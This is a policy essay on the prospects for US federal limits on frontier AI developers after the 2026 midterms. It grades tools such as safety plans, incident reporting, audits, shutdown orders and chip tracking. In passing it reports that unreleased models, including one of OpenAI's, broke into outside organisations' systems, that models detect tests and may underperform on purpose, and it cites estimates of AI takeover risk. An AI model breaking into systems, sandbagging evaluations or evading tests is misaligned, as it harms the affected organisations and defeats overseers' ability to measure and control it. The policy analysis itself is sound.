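| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans in the chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House majority | 218 | At least 259 | None | None |
| Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Veto, Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |
| Veto, House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 | About 18% |

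Democrats began the previous Congress with 47 senators, so they would have needed 13 of the 53 Republicans, or 25%, to get past a filibuster. They now need only 9% of Republican senators to do that, but would need 25% to override a veto. The election therefore helped them much more with getting a bill to the president than with overriding his veto.

Four Republican senators may not be hard to find. Josh Hawley has a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI, and Kennedy has proposed a kill switch. But Hawley and Kennedy each support their own proposal, and Thom Tillis, who rejected Trump's talk of a hoax, is retiring. In the House, at least six Republicans have signed on to the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, the SAFE AI Act or a bill on standards for AI agents. That is about a fifth of the number needed to override a veto.

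Recent votes show that many members will cross party lines when the president wants them to. The permitting law passed with the votes of 46 House Democrats and 15 Senate Democrats, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Voting to override a president of one's own party is much harder, so these figures probably overstate how many Republicans would break with the president on AI.

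Democrats also have to settle their own differences over licences, liability and taxes, and over which committee should write the bill. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI, while Chris Van Hollen preferred a joint panel of both chambers. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a new panel because it would take over part of their work. A dispute like this can take up months of a two-year Congress.

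A majority that can't override a veto still has some influence over AI companies. Committee chairs can demand documents and testimony, and Congress decides how much money agencies get to test models or sue states over their AI laws. Jones Walker expects these funding provisions to matter because the president has to negotiate over spending bills. None of this limits what developers may do unless it becomes law, but it could make a deal on preemption more attractive to the White House.

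### Leicht's forecast so far

Leicht predicted in early 2026 that Congress would remain deadlocked until the midterms, that a short window would then open, and that the presidential primaries would close it. Parts of this prediction can already be checked.

| Forecast | Position on 4 December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No federal AI law before the midterms | Congress had passed no limit on frontier developers | Right |
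| Supporters of preemption would fail to win over Democrats | Trahan and a few others joined, but no bill reached a vote | Mostly right |
| Little would happen except lawsuits over Executive Order 14365 | The June order, the break-in and the September accord followed | Partly wrong |
| The midterms would not make clear what voters wanted on AI | Polls gave very different impressions | Right |
| A window would open soon after the new Congress met | The new Congress had not met | Open |
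| Trump would probably sign what Congress passed | Trump opposed AI limits in September | Open |
| Primaries would close the window, from about late 2027 | Not yet due | Open |

He deserves only modest credit for correctly forecasting deadlock, since most bills fail in most years. His prediction about the window will be more informative. A binding law on frontier developers passed in spring or summer 2027 would support it. A major law passed in 2028, during both parties' primaries, would count against it, as would two years without one.

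Leicht's weakest assumption may be that Trump would not veto a rare agreement in Congress because doing so would hurt Vice President JD Vance, whom Leicht expected to run for president. Trump has since spoken strongly against AI guardrails, and he might see a veto as a defence of American companies against China. The National Law Review's forecast also depends, in effect, on whether Trump changes his mind. It says the Republicans' poor election result could make the administration reconsider, but it expects comprehensive legislation to stay out of reach without a major incident.

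### The lame-duck session on 4 December

On 3 December Trump signed the permitting law. Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, reports that new data centres must have a plan to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or build their own power supply. This requirement will apply to some dominant developers when they build data centres, but it does not limit the models they train there.

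The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act had not advanced. Both would lapse on 3 January unless leaders brought them to a vote or attached them to must-pass legislation, such as the bill to keep the government running after 11 December. Negotiators were discussing a funding extension of about three months, to late March. If they agreed, the new Democratic majorities would need to pass another funding bill within weeks of taking office, and could try to add an AI measure to it.

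The other was the annual defence bill, which was about to carry new limits on exports of AI chips. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include three measures. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling their most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a mechanism that tracks their location or the owner's stock. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Negotiators had not yet published the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it.

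These limits apply to chip suppliers, so they are only indirect evidence about developers, but their timing is instructive because a similar measure failed a year earlier. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded negotiators to remove the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Support for export limits was already strong in January 2026, when a House committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 to 2. Then in November a scandal forced Huang out of Nvidia for 11 days, drew attention to chips that might be reaching China, and weakened the company that had led the opposition. Trump had also repeatedly said that China should not have the most advanced chips, so supporters had less reason to fear a veto than the sponsors of a frontier AI bill do.

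An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. This objection weakened only after the politics had changed. On 30 November, with Congress close to requiring tracking, Nvidia said that its customers running AI cloud services outside the United States would have to use software that can show where its chips are. Nvidia may have finished the tool because of the threat of a law, or it may have had a workable one all along.

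## Whether the tools for limiting developers are ready

The dispute over chip tracking showed that claims that a tool doesn't exist should be checked, and the same is true of claims that one does. Congress could vote in 2027 on measures ranging from requirements to publish safety plans to shutdown orders. Each measure needs a target that regulators can define, a way to measure compliance and a way to stop breaches. The tools available in late 2026 differ greatly in how well they meet these requirements.

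### Gaps listed in 2024

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) catalogues the technical work that AI rules would depend on. This includes working out how to let outsiders examine a model without being able to steal it, how to confirm what a data centre has been computing, and how to make evaluators' tests reliable.

Some of these gaps have narrowed. California's law and the EU's code of practice now set out what a developer's safety plan should cover. METR's work inside Anthropic showed that outsiders can study unreleased models on a company's premises. Nvidia's software can show where a chip is.

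Reliable measurement has improved least and may have become harder. Models can often detect tests, and METR's tasks keep becoming too easy to measure the abilities of the best ones.

### The federal evaluator

Most federal proposals depend on one small office in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

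CAISI, the US center for AI safety, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has lost staff and has no permanent head. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned in July after three months, leaving the head of the parent institute in charge, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By August, members of Congress were asking why the office had stopped publishing its safety reports.

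Its independence is also in doubt. In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarised a report in The Information. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the office more money and influence.

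If a specialist costs a hypothetical $400,000 a year in pay and support, a $10 million budget covers only 25 people and leaves nothing for secure computers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, identifies expert staff and classified computing as the main constraints. Testing a model takes far less computation than training one, but people who can do the testing can earn much more at AI companies.

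Congress could relieve part of this shortage with more funding. In June a House committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill to write the office into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), though Congress would still have to provide the money later. Khan estimates that the draft bill from Obernolte and Trahan implied about $100 million a year, ten times the present budget. The evaluator's weakness is therefore partly a political choice, but more money would not immediately produce an agreed test for loss of control.

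### A test that cannot stop a release

Khan was reviewing OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, which proposes a federal law. The law would adopt the requirements shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws, override state laws on the same risks, and strengthen the federal evaluator. Once the evaluator had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before release.

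The evaluator could recommend changes but not block a release. A developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If the evaluator missed its legal deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan concludes that most of what would make the system work has yet to be built. The testing requirement would have force only in proportion to the evaluator's capacity, and would be weakest when the evaluator was busiest. Suppose each evaluation occupies a team for w weeks, there are k teams, and developers release n covered models a year. The share of models that the evaluator can finish is at most

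share = 52 × k ÷ (w × n)

In an invented example, an evaluator has two teams, each evaluation takes one team six weeks, and companies release 30 models a year. The evaluator can finish about 17 evaluations, covering 58% of the models, and the other 13 are released untested. Four teams could cover all 30 if the releases were evenly spaced, but companies often release models close together to match their rivals. A more thorough test could also reduce coverage. If each evaluation took 12 weeks, two teams would finish fewer than nine a year.

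Khan suggests giving a late evaluator a limited extension instead of letting the developer go ahead automatically. That would need only a different clause in the law, but developers would object that an underfunded office could delay them. A serious argument for OpenAI's design is that it prevents a single official from deciding what the public may use. The design is weakest against catastrophes, because neither publishing a warning nor suing afterwards would undo one.

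Eight days after OpenAI made its proposal, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. That would give the tests more force, but the evaluator would still lack the methods it needs, and its mistakes would do developers more harm.

### Plans, incident reports and audits

Published safety plans are the most ready tool. The main developers already write them, and California's law and the EU code supply templates. Khan therefore calls transparency the most build-ready part of OpenAI's proposal. Regulators can easily see whether a company has published a plan, but they can't easily see whether the plan leaves out something important. OpenAI would let developers remove trade secrets and security details, and Khan thinks those categories could cover almost anything. She recommends a fixed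 list of contents, a confidential full copy for the regulator, and someone to settle disputes over what a company may withhold.

Incident reporting has wide support, and several governments already require it, but defining a reportable incident is difficult. Khan's warning is based on the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, officials still had not settled which cyber incidents companies must report. A vague definition could produce thousands of trivial reports or almost none.

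The OpenAI proposal has a narrower gap, because it covers incidents involving "deployed models". It might have missed an incident about six weeks later, when OpenAI's own unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Congress could cover that kind of incident with a plain rule about unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, which would take less time than a general definition of dangerous model behaviour. Developers also can't report incidents they don't know about, and once they publish a model's weights, they no longer observe how people use it.

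Audits are further from ready. They lack common standards, and Khan finds that there are very few qualified auditors and that an auditor paid by the company it examines has a conflict of interest.

Khan asks why private firms should do the assessments at all. The federal government uses private assessors for cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check, but only about five companies build frontier models. Government assessors could start sooner and would not depend on the companies for their fees. This argument is weaker in December than it was in June, because the obvious government assessor has since lost its director and come under closer White House control. A mix of government and private auditors may be safer than relying on either alone.

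### Halts and shutdown orders

A capability-triggered halt would require a developer to stop training or releasing a model once it could do something specified, such as help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Developers' safety plans include voluntary versions, and the European Commission can restrict a model on the market. But Khan finds no agreed way to measure loss of control, recursive self-improvement, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI would leave it to the evaluator to develop the methods with the companies, which could let the companies influence what counts as dangerous.

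Hacking may be the easiest capability to define, because a model either gets into a protected test system or doesn't. But failing to get in doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, particularly if it might underperform on purpose. In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) doubts that any formal safety test before release would work well, because models have so many uses and change so fast. A halt during training would also require someone to monitor development inside the company.

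Officials could use shutdown orders much sooner, at least for models that run on the developer's own computers. The company can turn off access, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023, and anyone can check whether the service still responds. For a model used only inside the company, officials would need access to records or premises to know whether the company had obeyed. A shutdown order cannot recall weights that other people have copied.

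When to use a "kill switch" power is less settled than the power itself. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects more "kill switch" bills in the new Congress. Drafters could make such a power usable by tying it to observed events, such as ongoing unauthorised access to outside systems, rather than to predictions about what a model might do. However, the order would then sometimes come after the damage had occurred.

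### Chips and international agreements

Chip tracking has a clear target, because a chip is a physical object with an owner. The Commerce Department already licenses exports, and Khan considers stronger export controls the easiest part of OpenAI's wider plan to implement, since they need no new standard. It is less certain how well tracking would withstand a determined smuggler. Enforcement also depends on officials acting on what they learn. WilmerHale notes reports that the Commerce Department paused an inquiry into suspected chip smuggling, and that Democrats are investigating its approval of chip sales to China.

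Location tracking is mainly a tool for limiting developers outside the United States and for checking compliance with a future agreement. It doesn't limit what an American developer does with chips it lawfully owns in the United States, and a location signal doesn't reveal what a chip is computing.

#### Koonin's case against verification

Koonin argues that inspectors could not verify an international limit on AI development the way they verify nuclear agreements. Making a nuclear weapon requires special materials and large plants that give off detectable signs. Biological weapons are harder to find, but companies that make DNA to order can at least screen for dangerous sequences. He sees no equivalent for AI, because the chips and data centres it uses also serve ordinary businesses, the methods are public, and people can copy a finished model in seconds.

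His example is a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, trained on rented computers. From outside, he says, nobody could tell this from weather forecasting. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Models learn from word fragments called tokens. Training on 15 trillion tokens, a typical amount for a model of this size in 2024, takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about one-sixteenth of the 10^26 threshold in the American bills. Koonin's example therefore shows that a treaty could not catch medium-sized projects, but it is weak evidence about the largest ones, which need sites that governments can find.

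Time favours his argument, however, because better algorithms would let smaller and smaller sites reach the capabilities that a treaty was meant to limit.

Inspectors could learn more if governments let them in, but getting that permission is a political problem rather than a technical one. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, accepts that researchers have made real progress on verification. He doubts that the United States and China would accept what it requires of them, including outside access to confidential models and training methods. An agreement limited to very large data centres would need less access, much as the 1963 nuclear test ban needed no inspections.

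### Grades for the seven instruments

The grades below are judgements about late 2026. "Partly" means that the instrument would work for some important cases.

| Instrument | Definable target | Measurable compliance | Breaches stoppable | Main gap | Who identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Yes | Partly | Yes | No check on what companies leave out | Khan |
| Incident reporting | Partly | Partly | Partly | No settled definition of an incident | Khan |
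| Independent audits | Partly | Partly | Partly | Few auditors and no standard for a good plan | Khan |
| Capability-triggered halts | No | No | Partly | No agreed tests | Khan and Koonin |
| Shutdown orders | Partly | Partly | Partly | No reach over copied weights | Koonin, on copying |
| Chip tracking | Yes | Partly | Partly | Location doesn't reveal use | Koonin, on shared uses |
| International verification | Partly | No | No | Little to observe from outside, and costly access | Koonin and Leicht |

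A law can be justified even when the tools for enforcing it are only partly ready. Most tax authorities can't detect every false return, for example, but governments still collect taxes. But a test that misses one dangerous model in five would be much harder to accept for enforcing a halt meant to prevent a single catastrophe.

### The case that political will is the bottleneck

Many people who lobby for AI rules think this kind of grading misses the point, because useful measures are already known and governments aren't using even the tools they have. SaferAI, a group that rates developers' risk management, gave the best company 35%. A company that combined the best practices in the industry would have scored 59%. The gap suggests that companies could improve a good deal without new research, though a score of only 59% suggests that known practices are also inadequate.

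The argument's second premise is that companies won't adopt these measures voluntarily, because each fears losing ground to competitors. This seems right for burdensome measures. The premise is weaker for less burdensome ones, because OpenAI has supported some mandatory rules, and a company can gain from rules that also bind its rivals.

The next premise is that, if voluntary action falls short, binding rules depend on a few hundred or thousand decision-makers, most of whom have never seriously considered the risk. By one count from mid-2026, 40 members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as people. Awareness is probably necessary for the stronger limits, but a politician who understands the risk may still oppose a bill because of its cost, its effect on state law or competition with China.

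Supporters then argue that more political will would greatly reduce the danger. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, estimated the effect in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He put the risk that AI systems would take control from humans at 45% if only a handful of people in each company worked on safety measures, with little support, and at 7% if a strong international agreement allowed a long slowdown. These figures are his personal judgements, and by July 2026 he had raised the second to about 19%. That change lowered the estimated reduction in risk from 84% to 58%.

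His comparison also can't separate the effect of political will from the effect of having the tools, because a strong agreement includes working enforcement. If governments are willing to sign but have only a 50% chance of being able to verify the agreement, and a failed agreement leaves the risk at 45%, the expected risk is 0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 45%, or 26%. With the newer figure, it is 32%. On these invented odds, about half the benefit of political will depends on verification.

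The last premise is that advocates can raise political will in time, but do too little to raise it. According to a 2025 estimate, about 202 people research American AI governance and 56 advocate for particular policies, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. These figures don't show how much one more advocate would achieve. Advocates cite research on political persuasion in which even long doorstep conversations changed opinions only slightly. They conclude that politicians need to hear the same message repeatedly from several sources, which is plausible but hard to test.

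#### Starting before the harm

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, gives a reason to think that pushing for limits early can backfire. ChatGPT opened a political window in late 2022, before models had most of the dangerous abilities that safety groups wanted to regulate. The groups' warnings about AI and engineered diseases led some officials to expect danger sooner than the evidence later justified, and the groups lost credibility. Rules against future harms also impose immediate burdens, while their benefits remain invisible. After the fight over SB 1047, opponents knew who their allies were and what arguments to use.

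He would have used that window to build and protect public institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which met less resistance. Their expertise could then have influenced decisions when the risks became more concrete.

The later history of the American institute complicates this advice. Under a new administration it changed its name twice, lost its leaders and stopped publishing, so such institutions evidently need political protection too. Leicht had partly anticipated this. He wanted governments to fund these bodies and secure them in law, which Congress had not done. Britain's institute kept its funding through a change of government, so the approach can work.

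Advocates also reply that waiting for the technology to settle makes little sense if it will be changing just as fast in three years. They add that unreleased models had broken into real organisations' systems by late 2026, so the complaint that harms are hypothetical applies much less to hacking than it did in 2022. That complaint still applies to losing control of a superintelligent system. Leicht concedes that his case is weaker if AI might jump to dangerous abilities without a smaller-scale warning first.

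#### Where better tools would not help

Only one of Koonin's three objections to limiting AI development concerns verification. The other two are that countries abandon agreements when compliance becomes expensive, and that doctors, farmers and other beneficiaries of AI would oppose lasting restraint. Better inspection equipment would not remove either obstacle. His paper therefore partly supports people who emphasize politics, although they hope persuasion will change obstacles that he considers inherent.

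His objections are strongest against a worldwide limit. They are weaker against duties on five American companies, because a US court can enforce those duties. He warns that developers might move abroad or publish their models. To move, a company would have to persuade scarce staff to relocate and find new power supplies and data centres, so it would be very unlikely to move just to avoid publishing a plan or reporting an accident. It might consider moving if a licence kept its best product off the market for a year.

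Koonin recommends that developers keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to inspect in confidence. He also supports narrow agreements on AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons, attacks on nuclear command systems, and weapons that kill without meaningful human control. He considers these agreements more practical because they would sacrifice few benefits.

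European experts surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) also doubted that global rules would come soon. In mid-2024, 86% of respondents considered strong global instruments by 2030 desirable, but 68% rated their arrival neutral to unlikely. The 68% figure overstates their pessimism because it includes the 36% who chose the neutral answer. About 37% thought such instruments unlikely or very unlikely, and 28% likely or very likely.

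The panel had only 29 members, few of them from industry, and the survey predates Trump's second term. The members' doubts were largely political. They cited competition between countries and had little faith that the United Nations would act quickly. Asked what would keep Europe's AI Act useful as technology changed, they rated adequate resources for enforcement highest, ahead of a technology-neutral definition of AI. Khan has a similar concern about the American evaluator.

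Neither side has shown that the same obstacle holds back every policy tool. With more political will, the federal government could within months require developers to publish safety plans, because little else is missing. But a Congress determined to halt training when a model reaches a dangerous capability would still have to decide which test establishes that it has.

### What could be used in 2027

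If a political window opens in 2027, lawmakers will probably choose from proposals that already exist. gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem* gives three American precedents. The 2008 bank rescue grew from a three-page Treasury proposal written months before the crash. The 2022 cyber reporting law drew on recommendations that a commission had published nine months before a major hack became public. The PATRIOT Act of 2001 used surveillance proposals that had previously lacked enough support.

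All three proposals came from people inside or close to government, so they don't prove that outside advocates can do the same. The cyber law also shows that a proposal can be prepared without its definitions being ready.

| Instrument | Possible use in a 2027 law | Work that would have to begin now |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Immediate duty, copied from state law | A common format and rules on withheld material |
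| Incident reporting | Immediate duty for deaths, large losses and break-ins | A wider definition, tested on past incidents |
| Shutdown orders | Power over models on company computers | Procedures for checking models used internally |
| Chip tracking | Duty on exported chips | Independent tests against tampering |
| Independent audits | Duty with a later start date | Standards, training and secure access |
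| Capability-triggered halts | Power to adopt tests later | The tests themselves, beginning with hacking |
| International verification | Money for trials | Joint trials with other governments |

The same law could protect whistleblowers. Khan considers this one of the easiest measures to write, because American financial law and California's SB 53 provide templates. It would also make other duties easier to enforce, since employees may know about an incident or a misleading plan long before a regulator does.

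The order in which a law's parts take effect matters as much as their content. Khan mainly fears that Congress will cancel state laws at once, while the federal tests and auditors are still years away. Until those were ready, developers would have fewer duties in effect than before. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is operating. Trahan's November outline reduces the danger by letting stricter state laws stand.

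Some preparation can be done without new limits on developers. The funding bill that Congress expects to pass by late March 2027 could give the evaluator more money, if Trump signed it. States could draft common audit standards, and researchers could test several definitions of an incident against the events of 2026. Koonin wants more public money for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model has learned by examining its internal workings. Progress there could eventually give auditors and inspectors better evidence than test scores.

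For international agreements, Leicht recommends keeping short, separate proposals "in the drawer", so that leaders at an emergency summit could adopt one without accepting a whole system. He expects opportunities for agreement to follow a crisis or a sudden change in national interests, as when Britain could no longer afford the naval race that the Washington treaty halted in 1922. A ban on using AI to attack nuclear command systems could fit on a page, but an agreement to slow AI development would need inspectors, access rules and equipment that both sides trusted. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Greenblatt helped to write, depends on the United States and China agreeing to a slowdown by 2029. If trials of these measures began in 2027, there would be about two years to complete them.
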